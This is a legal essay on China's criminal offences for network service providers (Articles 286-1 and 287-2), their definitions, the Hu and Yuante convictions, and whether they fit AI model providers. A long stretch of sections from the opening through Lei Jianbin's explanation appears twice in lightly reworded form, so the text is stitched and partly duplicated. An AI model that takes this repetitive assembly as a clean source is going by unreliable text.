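# Criminal liability of online platforms in China, and whether it suits AI providers

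## Who counts as a provider, and how Chinese law punishes one

Since November 2015 China's Criminal Law has contained two offences that legislators wrote with online services in mind. Article 286-1, the refusal offence, covers a provider that fails a legal duty to keep its network secure, refuses a regulator's order to correct the failure and thereby causes serious harm. Article 287-2, the assistance offence, covers anyone who knowingly gives technical, advertising or payment help to other people's online crime. Both carry up to three years in prison. Prosecutors can also take the older approach of charging an operator with the crime its users committed, as they did with executives of the video service Qvod, who went to prison over the pornography on their platform.

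China's rules for online platforms address whether a company should be criminally liable when criminals use its service. The same question now applies to companies that offer AI models, since people can use a chatbot to draft a scam message much as they can use a web host to store a scam page. Whether China's approach suits AI companies depends on details of Chinese law, starting with which rules can create a criminal duty.

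### Which rules count

China's statutes, including the Criminal Law and the Cybersecurity Law, come from the national legislature, the National People's Congress, or from its Standing Committee. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the 2025 version of the Cybersecurity Law. Article 3 of the Criminal Law allows courts to convict only for acts that the law explicitly makes criminal, according to the bilingual text that the Peruvian legislator Gonza Castillo (2025) attached to *Oficio Nº205-2025-2026-CEMNCP/CR*, a report on a visit to Beijing.

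The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. The basic one for websites is the *互联网信息服务管理办法* (Measures on Internet Information Services, 2000), which requires commercial sites to get a licence and non-commercial ones to register. Ministries and agencies add departmental rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI, and many less formal provisions. Titles are a poor guide to rank, since the 2000 regulation and the 2023 rule both have *banfa* ("measures") in their titles and only the issuing body shows which ranks higher.

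A rule's legal rank matters because the refusal offence covers only duties in "laws and administrative regulations". The phrase comes from the Chinese text in *Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), reproduced by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. A company that ignores an agency's own rule may pay a fine, but on the wording of Article 286-1, the breach can lead to a conviction only if a statute or an administrative regulation contains the same duty. Cheng Yiqiao (2026), in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, an article on how criminal law should treat these duties, calls the offence a blank provision because its content has to come from other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law. Legislators wrote those laws mainly for risk prevention and day-to-day supervision.

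A draft statute on preventing cybercrime (*网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, NPC Observer, 2026) matters for the same reason. It would impose prevention duties on telecom, financial and internet companies, and if the legislature passes it, those duties will rank high enough in law for the refusal offence to cover them.

Chinese statutes are short and use loose terms such as "serious consequences", so the legislature allows the Supreme People's Court and the top prosecution office to issue judicial interpretations, which bind lower courts and prosecutors. The 2019 Interpretation, which governs both offences, has 19 articles and took effect on 1 November 2019, according to China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2019). Much of it replaces loose terms with numbers. For example, it sets the threshold for a leak of user information with serious consequences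 at 500 pieces of users' communications, location, credit or property data, as Xinhua's *Clarified rules on handling online information crime to take effect* (2019) reported.

In July 2025 the top court, the top prosecution office and the police ministry issued the 2025 Opinions on assistance cases. According to LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Issue Opinions to Combat Assistance in Cybercrimes*, they merge scattered standards for cases about SIM cards and bank cards. Opinions of this type rank a step below an interpretation, but judges follow them in practice.

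The Supreme People's Court also publishes typical cases, each with a note on its significance. They do not bind judges as precedents do in England or the United States, but they show which prosecutions the court approves of. In *Illegal Use of Information Networks by Tan Zhangyu, Zhang Yuan, et al* (2019), the defendants promoted a client's "click-farming" advertisement, which offered pay for fake shopping orders. They did it for the money and clearly knew it was a fraud. They were convicted of a third internet offence, illegal use of information networks (Article 287-1), which dates from the same 2015 amendment.

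### Who is a provider

Only a "network service provider" can commit the refusal offence, and the 2015 text left the term undefined. Lawyers had to guess. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Criminal Law Related to Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*, a post on a law firm's blog, took the term to cover telecom companies and websites alike. Four years later, when the Supreme People's Court's *Judicial interpretations on several information networks-related crimes issued* (2019) announced the 2019 Interpretation, the range of possible defendants came first among its contents. Article 1 of the interpretation counts any organisation or individual that provides one of these:

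- access, computing, storage or transmission, including internet connections and domain names;
- applications, a long list that includes publishing, search, instant messaging, payment, online booking, shopping, games, livestreaming, website building, security, advertising and app stores;
- public services over a network, such as e-government, energy, transport, finance, education and health care.

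Each category of provider is open-ended, and the definition covers one person running a website as well as a telecom company.

The 2019 Interpretation's definition of a provider is also crude. In *网络服务提供者的刑法责任比较研究*, a comparative study that predates the Interpretation, Wang Huawei attributed the unclear limits of providers' criminal liability in China partly to the lack of a proper typology. German and EU law classify providers by whether they supply content, give access, cache data or host it, and set a separate limit of responsibility for each type. The 2019 definition does not supply such a typology, because it puts access, storage and transmission into a single category and sets no limits for any of them. It settles who can commit the offence but not how much each type of provider has to do.

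No item on the list mentions AI. In a hypothetical case, one company, the model provider, trains a language model and sells access to it through a programming interface. A small firm, the app operator, builds a letter-writing app on that model. A customer of the firm, the user, has the app write friendly messages about a flat that does not exist and keeps the deposits of would-be tenants. The user's fraud is the underlying crime. For the model provider, it is also downstream misuse, because the company does not direct the user and probably does not know the user exists.

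The app operator easily fits the applications category. The model provider probably counts as well, since it answers every request on its own computers. A company that only publishes model weights for others to download is harder to classify, because it may not be serving anyone after the download. This classification matters much less for the assistance offence, because Article 287-2 applies to anyone who helps.

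### Punishing the company and its managers

Chinese law calls an offence by an organisation a unit crime. Under Article 30 of the Criminal Law, a company can be guilty only of crimes for which the law provides this form of liability. Under Article 31, the usual punishment is a fine for the company and criminal punishment for the managers directly in charge and other staff directly responsible.

Both offences include a clause to this effect. A prosecutor who had a case against the letter-writing firm could therefore charge the firm, its founder and the engineer who ran the part of the service at issue. The 2015 amendment also lets courts bar people from their occupation for three to five years after release if their crime abused that occupation or violated its specific duties.

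### Acting, knowing and helping

Most crimes consist of doing something, as when the user in the example lies to tenants and takes their money. A failure to act is a crime only when the law has imposed a duty to act, so a bystander who notices the fake listing and does nothing commits no offence. The refusal offence punishes a failure to act, so the prosecution must first establish a duty. The assistance offence instead requires a contribution, such as hosting, storage, advertising or handling payments.

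The defendant's state of mind matters just as much. Article 14 of the Criminal Law defines intent as clearly knowing that one's act will harm society and either hoping for that harm or being indifferent to it. If the founder of the letter-writing firm reads the messages, understands the fraud and keeps the account open because the customer pays on time, that indifference counts as intent, even though the founder would rather the customer were honest.

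Under Article 15, a person is negligent if they should have foreseen the harm but carelessly did not, or if they foresaw it but too readily assumed it would not happen. A founder who should have noticed four hundred identical messages about one flat but never looked is negligent in this sense. Courts can punish negligence only where the law expressly provides for it, and the law does not do so for either offence. Article 287-2 instead opens with *mingzhi* ("clearly knowing"), a word that also appears in the definition of intent. China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2015) translates it as being "well aware" of the other person's crime.

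Under Article 25, people who commit an intentional crime together commit a joint crime. The principal organises the crime or plays the main part in it. An accomplice has a secondary or supporting role, and the court must give the accomplice a lighter punishment or none. People who are only careless cannot be parties to a joint crime. These rules make online fraud cases difficult for prosecutors, because the helper and the fraudster may never have spoken and the fraudster may be out of reach.

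### Why legislators added the offences in 2015

The Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law was meant partly to close that gap. According to NPC Observer's *Amendment (IX) to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*, the Standing Committee considered it three times from October 2014 to August 2015 and passed it on 29 August by 153 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. It took effect on 1 November.

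Ten days later Lei Jianbin, deputy head of the criminal law office under the Standing Committee, explained the thinking at a forum held by the internet regulator (Zhejiang Online, 2015). On the assistance offence, Lei described online crime as an industry with a division of labour, in which specialists in hosting, advertising or payment lower the costs of fraud and make the criminals harder to catch. Lei's example was a group that collects identity details, opens large numbers of bank cards and moves the proceeds for fraudsters. A separate offence lets a court convict such helpers if there is enough evidence of the help itself, even if the police never catch the fraudster. The penalty is fairly light. But Lei said that if investigators uncover the whole scheme and find that the helper regularly moves money for a gang, the court should treat the helper as an important member of the gang and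 convict the helper of the more serious crime.

Deng Jinting points out in *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化* that a 2009 amendment had already made it a crime to supply programs and tools for breaking into computer systems. The 2015 offence was broader and dealt with help to online crime in general, because such help had become common.

Lei gave the refusal offence a different purpose. A provider that knowingly colludes in a customer's crime is already part of a joint crime, so the new offence mainly concerns providers that do not know of the crime. The offence still requires intent. A provider may not know what a particular customer is doing, but once a regulator has ordered it to fix a failing, it knows of the failing, and in Lei's account its refusal to comply shows a guilty will. Lei also called criminal law the last barrier, behind ordinary regulation, and presented regulators and providers as partners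 with the same basic interest in preventing crime.

Weeks before the vote on the draft, Amnesty International's *Submission to the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission* (2015) warned that providers would censor more to avoid prison and fines.

### Primary responsibility

The two offences are the criminal end of a much larger system of platform regulation. Its slogan is "primary responsibility" (*zhuti zeren*), meaning that the platform, and not only the state or the person who posts, has to keep illegal content off the service. *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, a 2025 chapter, traces the idea to the State Council's regulation of 2000, which required internet services to stop the spread of illegal content as soon as they found it.

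## Who counts as a provider, and how Chinese law punishes one

Since November 2015, China's Criminal Law has contained two offences aimed at online services. Under Article 286-1, the refusal offence, a provider commits a crime if it fails a legal duty to keep its network secure, refuses a regulator's order to correct the failure, and thereby causes serious harm. Article 287-2, the assistance offence, covers anyone who knowingly gives technical, advertising or payment help to other people's online crime. Both carry up to three years in prison. Prosecutors can also use an older method and charge an operator with the crime its users committed, as they did with executives of the video service Qvod, who went to prison over the pornography on their platform.

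These rules address whether a company should be criminally liable when criminals use its service. The same question now applies to companies that offer AI models, since people can use a chatbot to draft a scam message much as they can use a web host to store a scam page. Whether China's approach suits AI companies depends on details of Chinese law that an outsider would not guess, starting with which rules can create a criminal duty.

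### Which rules count

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee pass statutes, including the Criminal Law and the Cybersecurity Law. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the 2025 version of the Cybersecurity Law. Article 3 of the Criminal Law allows courts to convict only for acts that the law explicitly makes criminal. The wording is in the bilingual text attached to a Peruvian legislator's report on a visit to China, in *Oficio Nº205-2025-2026-CEMNCP/CR* (Gonza Castillo, 2025).

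The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. The basic one for websites is the Measures on Internet Information Services (互联网信息服务管理办法, 2000), which requires commercial sites to have a licence and non-commercial ones to register. Ministries and agencies add departmental rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI, and many less formal provisions. Rank depends on the issuing body rather than the title, so the 2000 regulation outranks the 2023 rule even though both are called *banfa* ("measures").

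A rule's legal rank matters because the refusal offence covers only duties in "laws and administrative regulations", a phrase in the Chinese text reproduced in the *Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. A company that ignores an agency's own rule may be fined, but on the wording of Article 286-1 it can be convicted only if a statute or an administrative regulation contains the same duty. Cheng Yiqiao's *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开* (2026), an article on how criminal law should treat these duties, calls the offence a blank provision. Its content has to come from other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, and those laws mainly serve risk prevention and day-to-day supervision.

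A draft statute on preventing cybercrime, NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), matters for the same reason. It would put prevention duties on telecom, financial and internet companies. If the legislature passes it, those duties will be set by statute, so the refusal offence can cover them.

Chinese statutes are short and use loose terms such as "serious consequences", so the legislature allows the Supreme People's Court and the top prosecution office to issue judicial interpretations, which bind lower courts and prosecutors. The 2019 Interpretation, which governs both offences, has 19 articles and took effect on 1 November 2019, according to China Justice Observer's *Interpretation on Several Issues concerning the Application of Laws* (2019). Much of it replaces loose terms with numbers. For example, the threshold for a leak of user information with "serious consequences" is 500 pieces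 of users' communications, location, credit or property data, according to Xinhua's *Clarified rules on handling online information crime to take effect* (2019).

In practice, courts also follow opinions, which rank a step below interpretations. In July 2025 the top court, the top prosecution office and the police ministry issued the 2025 Opinions on assistance cases. LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Issue Opinions to Combat Assistance in Cybercrimes* describes how the Opinions merge scattered standards for cases about SIM cards and bank cards.

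The Supreme People's Court also publishes typical cases. These do not bind judges as precedents do in England or the United States, but they show which prosecutions the court approves of. In *Illegal Use of Information Networks by Tan Zhangyu, Zhang Yuan, et al* (2019), the defendants promoted a client's "click-farming" advertisement, which offered pay for fake shopping orders. They clearly knew it was a fraud and did it for the money. They were charged with a third internet offence, illegal use of information networks (Article 287-1), which dates from the same 2015 amendment.

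### Who is a provider

Only a "network service provider" can commit the refusal offence, and the 2015 text left the term undefined. Lawyers had to guess. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Criminal Law Related to Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*, a post on a law firm's blog, took the term to cover telecom companies and websites alike. Four years later, when the Supreme People's Court's *Judicial interpretations on several information networks-related crimes issued* (2019) announced the 2019 Interpretation, the range of possible defendants came first among its contents. Article 1 of the interpretation counts any organisation or individual that provides one of these:

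- access, computing, storage or transmission, including internet connections and domain names;
- applications, a long list that includes publishing, search, instant messaging, payment, online booking, shopping, games, livestreaming, website building, security, advertising and app stores;
- public services over a network, such as e-government, energy, transport, finance, education and health care.

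Each category of provider is open-ended, and a person who runs a website alone counts as a provider, as does a telecom company.

The 2019 Interpretation's definition of a provider is crude. Wang Huawei's *网络服务提供者的刑法责任比较研究*, an earlier comparative study of providers' criminal liability, attributed the unclear limits of that liability in China partly to the lack of a proper typology. German and EU law sort providers by technical function, into those that supply content, give access, cache data or host it, and set a separate limit of responsibility for each type. The 2019 definition does not fix the problem, because it puts access, storage and transmission into a single category and attaches no limits to any of them. It therefore establishes who can commit the offence but not how much each type of provider has to do.

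No item on the list mentions AI. Suppose one company trains a language model and sells access to it through a programming interface, and a small firm uses that model to build an app that writes letters. The company is the model provider, and the firm is the app operator. A customer of the firm, the user, has the app write friendly messages about a flat that does not exist and keeps the deposits of would-be tenants. The user's fraud is the underlying crime. For the model provider, it is also downstream misuse, because the company does not direct the user and probably does not know that the user exists.

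The app operator easily fits the applications category. The model provider probably counts as well, since it answers every request on its own computers. A company that only publishes model weights for download is harder to classify, because it may not be serving anyone after the download. This classification matters much less for the assistance offence, because Article 287-2 applies to anyone who helps.

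### Punishing the company and its managers

Chinese law calls an offence by an organisation a unit crime. Under Article 30 of the Criminal Law, a company can be guilty only of crimes for which the law provides unit liability. Article 31 usually imposes a fine on the company and criminal punishment on the managers directly in charge and other staff directly responsible.

Both offences include such a clause, so a prosecutor with a case against the letter-writing firm could charge the firm, its founder and the engineer who ran the part of the service at issue. The 2015 amendment also lets courts bar people from their occupation for three to five years after release if their crime abused that occupation or violated its specific duties.

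### Acting, knowing and helping

Most crimes consist of doing something, as when the user in the example lies to tenants and takes their money. A failure to act is a crime only when the law imposes a duty to act, so a bystander who notices the fake listing and does nothing commits no offence. The refusal offence punishes a failure to act, so the prosecution must first show that the provider had a duty. The assistance offence instead requires a contribution, such as hosting, storage, advertising or handling payments.

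The defendant's state of mind matters just as much. Under Article 14 of the Criminal Law, a person acts with intent if they clearly know that their act will cause harm to society and either hope for that harm or are indifferent to it. The founder of the letter-writing firm therefore acts with intent if they read the messages, understand the fraud and keep the account open because the customer pays on time, even if they would rather the customer were honest.

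Under Article 15, a person is negligent if they should have foreseen the harm and carelessly did not, or if they foresaw it and too readily assumed that it was preventable. A founder who should have noticed four hundred identical messages about one flat, but never looked, is negligent. Courts can punish negligence only where the law expressly provides for it, and it does not do so for either offence. Article 287-2 opens with *mingzhi*, the word for clear knowledge that also appears in the definition of intent. China Law & Practice's *Legislation roundup* (2015) translates it as being "well aware" of the other person's crime.

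Under Article 25, people who intentionally commit a crime together commit a joint crime. The principal organises it or plays the main part. An accomplice has a secondary or supporting role, and the court must give them a lighter punishment or none. People who were merely careless cannot be parties to a joint crime. These rules make online cases difficult for prosecutors, because the helper and the fraudster may never have spoken and the fraudster may be out of reach.

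### Why legislators added the offences in 2015

Legislators meant the Ninth Amendment to the Criminal Law partly to close that gap. The Standing Committee considered it three times between October 2014 and August 2015, and passed it on 29 August by 153 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions (NPC Observer, *Amendment (IX) to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*). It took effect on 1 November.

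Ten days later, Lei Jianbin, deputy head of the criminal law office under the Standing Committee, explained the thinking at a forum held by the internet regulator (Zhejiang Online, 2015). On the assistance offence, he described online crime as an industry with a division of labour, in which specialists in advertising or payment lower the costs of crime and make the criminals harder to catch. He gave the example of a group that collects identity details, opens large numbers of bank cards and moves the proceeds for fraudsters. A separate offence lets a court convict such helpers on sufficient evidence of the help itself, even if the police never catch the fraudster. The penalty is fairly light. But if investigators uncover the whole scheme and find that the helper regularly moved money for a gang, Lei said, the court should treat the helper as an important member of the gang and convict them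 of the corresponding crime.

An amendment in 2009 had already made it a crime to supply programs and tools for breaking into computer systems, as Deng Jinting notes in *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化*. The 2015 offence was broader and dealt with help to online crime in general, because such help had become common.

Lei gave the refusal offence a different purpose. A provider that knowingly colludes in a customer's crime is already part of a joint crime, so the new offence mainly concerns providers that do not know of the crime. The offence still requires intent, and in Lei's account a provider shows a guilty will by refusing a correction order. It may not know what a particular customer is doing, but once a regulator has told it to fix a failing, it knows about the failing. Lei also called criminal law the last barrier, behind ordinary regulation, and presented regulators and providers as partners with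 the same basic interest in preventing crime.

Amnesty International's *Submission to the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission* (2015) warned in the month of the vote that the draft might lead providers to censor more to avoid prison and fines.

### Primary responsibility

The two offences are the most severe part of a much larger system of control based on "primary responsibility" (*zhuti zeren*), the principle that platforms must keep illegal content off their services, including content that users post. The chapter *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) traces the idea to the State Council's regulation of 2000, which already required internet services to watch for illegal content and stop its spread immediately. In an April 2016 speech, Xi Jinping said that "Internet companies should take the primary responsibility", with regulators supervising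 them more strictly. Every relevant regulation since 2017 has included the phrase, and the Cyberspace Administration of China had already used it in its 2016 provisions on search engines (*互联网信息搜索服务管理规定*). Those provisions require search companies to review information and patrol public content in real time. If a company finds results with clearly banned content, it must stop showing them, keep the records and report to the regulator.

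Other platforms have similar duties, such as checking users' real identities and keeping user records for at least sixty days. Regulators mostly enforce these duties without the criminal courts. They summon executives, suspend services, pull apps from stores and issue fines, which are capped at 500,000 yuan for content violations. Between January and November 2021 they fined the microblogging platform Weibo 44 times, for a total of 14.3 million yuan (about 2.2 million dollars). Prosecutions of executives are rare. Platforms seldom appeal against a regulator's decision, although the law allows it. In extreme cases the government can revoke a platform's licence. A company in that position has little reason to defy a correction order, and the refusal offence requires such defiance.

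## The crime of refusing a regulator's correction order

To convict under Article 286-1, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant had a legal duty, received a correction order and refused to comply, and that one of four consequences followed: illegal information spread on a large scale, user information leaked with serious results, evidence in a criminal case was lost in serious circumstances, or there were "other serious circumstances", which the article does not define. Courts can impose up to three years in prison, short-term detention or public surveillance (a sentence served in the community), and can add a fine or impose a fine alone. If the same conduct also amounts to a more serious crime, the court applies the heavier provision.

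A provider can therefore run a careless service for years without committing this offence, as long as no regulator orders it to make corrections. In August 2018, a driver who found passengers through the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi robbed, raped and killed a passenger in the city of Yueqing. The driver had first persuaded the passenger to cancel the booking, to stay out of the platform's records. Didi admitted that it had not responded in time to a complaint made about the same driver the day before. Cheng thinks that Didi had a duty to help, because it alone held the driver's identity, the route and the complaint record. Regulators summoned the company and ordered a complete overhaul, but only after the killing. Unless an earlier order already covered complaint handling, Didi's slow response was not a refusal to comply with a correction order.

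### Where the duty comes from

Many of the duties are in the Cybersecurity Law. A penalty scale used by the Beijing police quotes the 2016 wording of two of its articles. Article 21 requires network operators to adopt internal security rules, name a person responsible for security, take technical measures against viruses and intrusions, monitor the network, keep logs for at least six months, and classify, back up and encrypt data. Article 25 requires them to have an emergency plan, deal promptly with vulnerabilities and attacks, and report incidents to the authorities.

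Some of these duties are easy to check, since a company either has six months of logs or does not. A duty to take "technical measures" against intrusion is much harder to apply in a criminal trial, because every company takes some measures and no company stops every intruder. Some sentences in the statute impose no duty on anyone and would be a poor basis for a prosecution. Under Article 7 of the 2025 version, for example, the state advocates "honest, trustworthy, healthy, and civilized online conduct" (CSET's translation).

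Chinese scholars have tried to list the duties the offence covers. One proposal has four: helping law enforcement, retaining data, protecting user information, and controlling illegal content and activity. In *On the Information Network Security Management Obligations of Network Service Providers*, Zou (2020) gave a longer list that covers security safeguards, data storage and encryption, reporting and repair once a risk is found, real-name user registration, a complaints system and regular risk assessments. Zou pointed out that the scope of the duty directly determines how far the offence extends, and wanted criminal courts to judge that scope with some independence from administrative law.

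Cheng doubts that longer lists help. A list with no principle behind it leaves the judge free to pick whichever item fits the case, so more detail does not mean narrower liability. Cheng would first remove requirements that only express a policy aim, or that plainly exceed what a provider in that position can do, and then divide the remainder into three types:

- A continuing duty carries an existing offline rule over to the internet. If a platform sells investment advice without a licence, the main wrong is the unlicensed business, and the court should look to the crime that already covers it.
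- A reshaping duty arises when the platform's own design changes how the harm happens, for example by caching and speeding up the delivery of illegal files.
- A compensating duty rests on the platform's hold over data that the police or victims need and cannot get elsewhere, as in the Didi case.

The division matters because the refusal offence under Article 286-1 carries at most three years in prison. If a platform's design has made it a participant in its users' crime, Cheng wants the court to convict it of that crime instead. This is a scholar's proposal, and no court has to follow it.

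The draft cybercrime statute of January 2026 would make the list longer and more technical. Article 5 of the text hosted by NPC Observer refers providers to the mandatory requirements of national standards as well as to statutes and administrative regulations. A technical standard ranks far below a statute and could not be the basis for the offence on its own, but if a statute orders companies to follow the standard, a prosecutor could argue that breaking the standard breaks the statute. The draft also covers foreign organisations that serve users in mainland China, and it puts the police ministry in charge of the whole effort against cybercrime.

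### What counts as an order

China Law & Practice's *Interpretation on Several Issues Concerning the Application of the Law* (2019) records the number and dates of the 2019 Interpretation, whose Article 2 sets the requirements for a correction order. The order must come from a body that supervises network security under a statute or administrative regulation, such as the internet regulator, the telecom authorities or the police. It must also be in writing, as a rectification notice or another official document, so a phone call from an official asking a company to remove a post is not enough.

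The second paragraph of Article 2, which Cheng quotes in full, governs how a court decides whether a provider "refused". Judges have to consider together:

- whether the order had a basis in statutes or administrative regulations;
- whether the measures and the deadline were clear and reasonable;
- whether the provider was able to do what the regulator demanded.

If a regulator demands that a small forum "strengthen content management" at once, the demand would do badly on clarity, because the forum cannot tell what would satisfy the regulator. If the regulator instead requires the forum to remove forty listed posts within two days, the forum can comply, and a court can tell whether it did. The ability test protects a provider that tries to comply and fails. For example, a web host that stores encrypted files for a customer could not comply with an order to separate the legal files from the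 illegal ones, because it cannot read them.

This is a sensible test, with one weakness in the drafting. The three points are factors for a court to weigh, in a list that ends with "and other factors", so the wording does not rule out a conviction based on an order with no legal basis. Article 286-1 itself has to fill that gap. It requires a duty set by a statute or administrative regulation, and without such a duty there is no offence.

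Most refusals never reach a criminal court. Under the 2016 wording of the Cybersecurity Law, a first breach of Article 21 or 25 with no harmful result led to a correction order and a warning. Under the Beijing scale, a company that ignored a police order, or broke the rules again after one, faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 14,000 dollars), and its responsible managers faced fines of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. The legislature has since amended the law.

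The administrative fine and the crime begin in the same way, but the crime has stricter conditions. A regulator could impose the fine for either a refusal or a harmful result, so a company whose data leaked could be fined even if nobody had warned it. The crime requires both the refusal and the result.

### How much harm is enough

The Interpretation sets numerical thresholds for the first two listed consequences. For the spread of illegal information, the figures usually quoted are 200 video files or 2,000 items of any other kind. For leaks, the lowest threshold is 500 items of sensitive data, and Xinhua also reported a threshold of 5,000 items for less sensitive information.

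The leak thresholds were issued when the authorities were already pressing companies over personal data. In the week the Interpretation came out, Yin (2019) reported in the business magazine Caixin on several measures taken in quick succession: new protections for children's privacy, a financial regulator's inquiry into companies that "scraped" personal data for abusive debt collectors, and a decision by WeChat, China's dominant messaging service, to stop outside developers from reusing its users' information.

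These thresholds are low. A popular video site could pass 200 illegal files in an afternoon, and a leak of 500 records would hardly make the news. The thresholds screen out some lapses by small websites but almost none by big platforms. For big platforms, the correction order is therefore almost the only thing that separates an ordinary lapse from a crime.

The harm must also result from the failure. Article 286-1 uses the word *zhishi* ("causing") for each of its three specific consequences. Cheng worries that courts can neglect this causal link and treat the harm as a separate requirement. Regulators then overlook a defect until something goes wrong, when there is pressure to hold somebody criminally responsible. Courts would do better to ask whether obeying the order would probably have prevented the harm. If a company ignores a regulator's order to keep its logs for six months, and a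 thief then steals its customer records through an unrelated flaw, the refusal did not cause the leak.

### Hu's proxy service

The clearest of the known convictions concerns a one-person business. From July 2015 to December 2016, a defendant Cheng calls Hu rented servers inside and outside China, wrote software that let people get around the state's blocks on foreign websites, and rented it out under names such as Tuxingsun. More than 2,000 people in China used it.

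The police called Hu in in March and June 2016 and demanded that the service stop. On 20 October they issued a formal penalty for setting up an unauthorised channel to the international internet. They ordered Hu to disconnect, gave a warning and a fine, and confiscated the proceeds. Hu kept renting out the software until 30 December and earned more from it. After a phone call from the police, Hu came in, confessed, handed over all the proceeds and paid a fine in advance. The court in Pudong, Shanghai, which registered the case in 2018, convicted Hu of the refusal offence.

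The evidence of refusal is very strong. The police told Hu exactly what to do, and Hu could have complied in a minute by switching off the servers, but kept selling for more than two months after the October order. The two earlier conversations help show what Hu knew. The penalty of 20 October is the safer basis under the written-form rule, although Hu's conduct took place almost three years before the Interpretation took effect.

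The duty element is less straightforward. Hu's business broke two sets of rules on international connections. One is a State Council regulation, which ranks high enough to support a charge under Article 286-1. The other is a ministry's rule on international gateways, which could not have supported the charge alone. Both mainly prohibit people from using certain channels. Calling this a duty to *manage* network security is something of a stretch, because Hu's customers were using the service for exactly the purpose Hu sold it for, so Hu had not failed to control them.

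It is also hard to tell which of the listed consequences applied. Hu leaked no user data and destroyed no evidence, and the facts do not include a count of illegal items that spread through the service. Presumably the court relied on the open-ended last item, "other serious circumstances". Cheng puts the case among the compensating duties, because a channel of this kind makes it harder for the authorities to identify, block and trace traffic. Cheng adds that courts should not usually treat such cases as crimes straight away, and that when they do, they should stay within Article 286-1 and examine carefully how far the provider resisted the order. That seems right as far as it goes, but Hu's offence still looks a good deal like plain disobedience, with the continued running of the business counted as the consequence.

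### Yuante's recycled numbers

The second conviction is of an employee, and the link between the order and the wrongdoing is much looser. Li was a senior operations manager at Yuante, a Beijing telecom company, and handled its dealings with Yafeida, a firm in Shandong. The two companies traded in "industry cards", SIM cards that telecom companies issue for business use. In September 2018 Li let Yafeida choose from 30,000 to 40,000 recycled cards, whose numbers had belonged to earlier customers before Yuante cut them off, and had the chosen cards made up and issued. Yafeida registered them in breach of the real-name rules, which require a telecom company to know who holds each number, and resold them.

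The buyers wanted the numbers because some were still linked to the previous owners' WeChat accounts. Some people forget to unlink their account when they give up a number, and whoever holds the SIM card next may be able to get into it. Thieves took over a large number of WeChat accounts this way.

In 2016 the telecom authority penalised Yuante for breaking the real-name rules and ordered an immediate correction. In 2017 the industry ministry named it in two notices on the same subject and told it to correct the problem. The Panlong district court in Kunming, which registered the case in 2020, held that Li was responsible for checking, assessing and reviewing how customers used the industry cards, and had pushed ahead with the business despite the repeated orders. It convicted Li of the refusal offence.

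Whether anyone at Yuante had refused an order depends on how broadly the orders are read. They concerned real-name registration, but the harm came from letting a reseller pick through old phone numbers that still opened strangers' accounts. On a narrow reading, a provider refuses only what the order names, and these orders did not name the recycling of numbers. On a broad reading, an order puts the provider on notice about a whole area of its business, so new trouble in that area shows that it never really complied. The Beijing police scale for fines similarly treats a repeat breach after an order like open defiance of one.

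Cheng takes a position between the two. Public documents do not detail what the regulators told Yuante to do, but the orders were enough to identify a type of risk, and a company that continues or worsens that type of risk has refused to comply. However, prosecutors may not substitute a duty that the order did not cover, even if it is also a network security duty. An order about real names could support a case about false registration, but not one about missing backups.

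This reading is better than either extreme. A strict reading would let a company correct the one fault named in the letter and continue the same business in a slightly different form, while the broad reading would leave a company exposed to prosecution indefinitely after any order. But a "type of risk" can be described widely or narrowly. Yuante's orders covered the risk that criminals get hold of phone numbers under false names. They did not cover the risk that a number's new holder can open the old holder's accounts, because that can happen even when the new holder registered under their real name. The court's result depends on the first description, and a defence lawyer would have insisted on the second.

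The two-year gap between the first order and the deal with Yafeida is also awkward, because it is unclear from Cheng's account whether Yuante ignored the early orders all along, or fixed the original faults and then found a new way to break the rules. If it did the latter, "relapsed" would be more accurate than "refused".

The conviction also raises the question of who refused, because the regulators had addressed Yuante and the person convicted was Li. Cheng's own standard for convicting an individual is demanding. The order must actually have been delivered, the person must have had the power to carry it out, and the person must have stalled or done nothing. In a hypothetical case, a regulator finds that children are being tricked into sending large sums to livestream hosts. It orders the platform to build age checks and spending limits by a deadline, and orders the head of livestreaming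 to take down the offending channel within 24 hours, freeze the accounts, save the records and report back. The head of livestreaming can take down a channel, but age checks need engineers, money and new rules. If the age checks never appear, the fault should ordinarily lie with the company and the managers who run it.

Li probably had the necessary power, since Li ran the industry-card business. Cheng's summary states that Li also knew the real-name and security requirements, but not whether Li had read the orders of 2016 and 2017. This matters because Article 286-1 depends on the difference between knowing a rule and knowing that a regulator has already told the company to stop breaking it.

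### Why scholars call it a zombie clause

Two convictions in two district courts are few for a provision aimed at the whole of China's internet. Chinese scholars call it a "zombie clause" because it remains in force but courts have rarely used it in about ten years. Cheng repeats the label but gives no number of cases, so "rarely" is better read as the considered view of specialists than as a statistic.

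Cheng's explanation starts with the offence's blank drafting, which leaves other laws to define what a platform must do. Those laws make broad demands that suit an inspector, who can return next month and ask for more. A criminal court needs to know what the defendant had to do by a particular date, and judges find it hard to derive that from such broad demands. Cheng rejects the idea that there are few cases because there is little danger online.

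The order requirement removes many more cases. Li Bencan, a criminal law scholar whose 2017 article Cheng cites, complained that if regulators act late or miss a problem, a provider can neglect security for years, cause great harm and still fall outside the offence. The companies with the most to lose tend to obey correction orders, and the known defendants were a person renting out proxy software and a manager at a telecom company.

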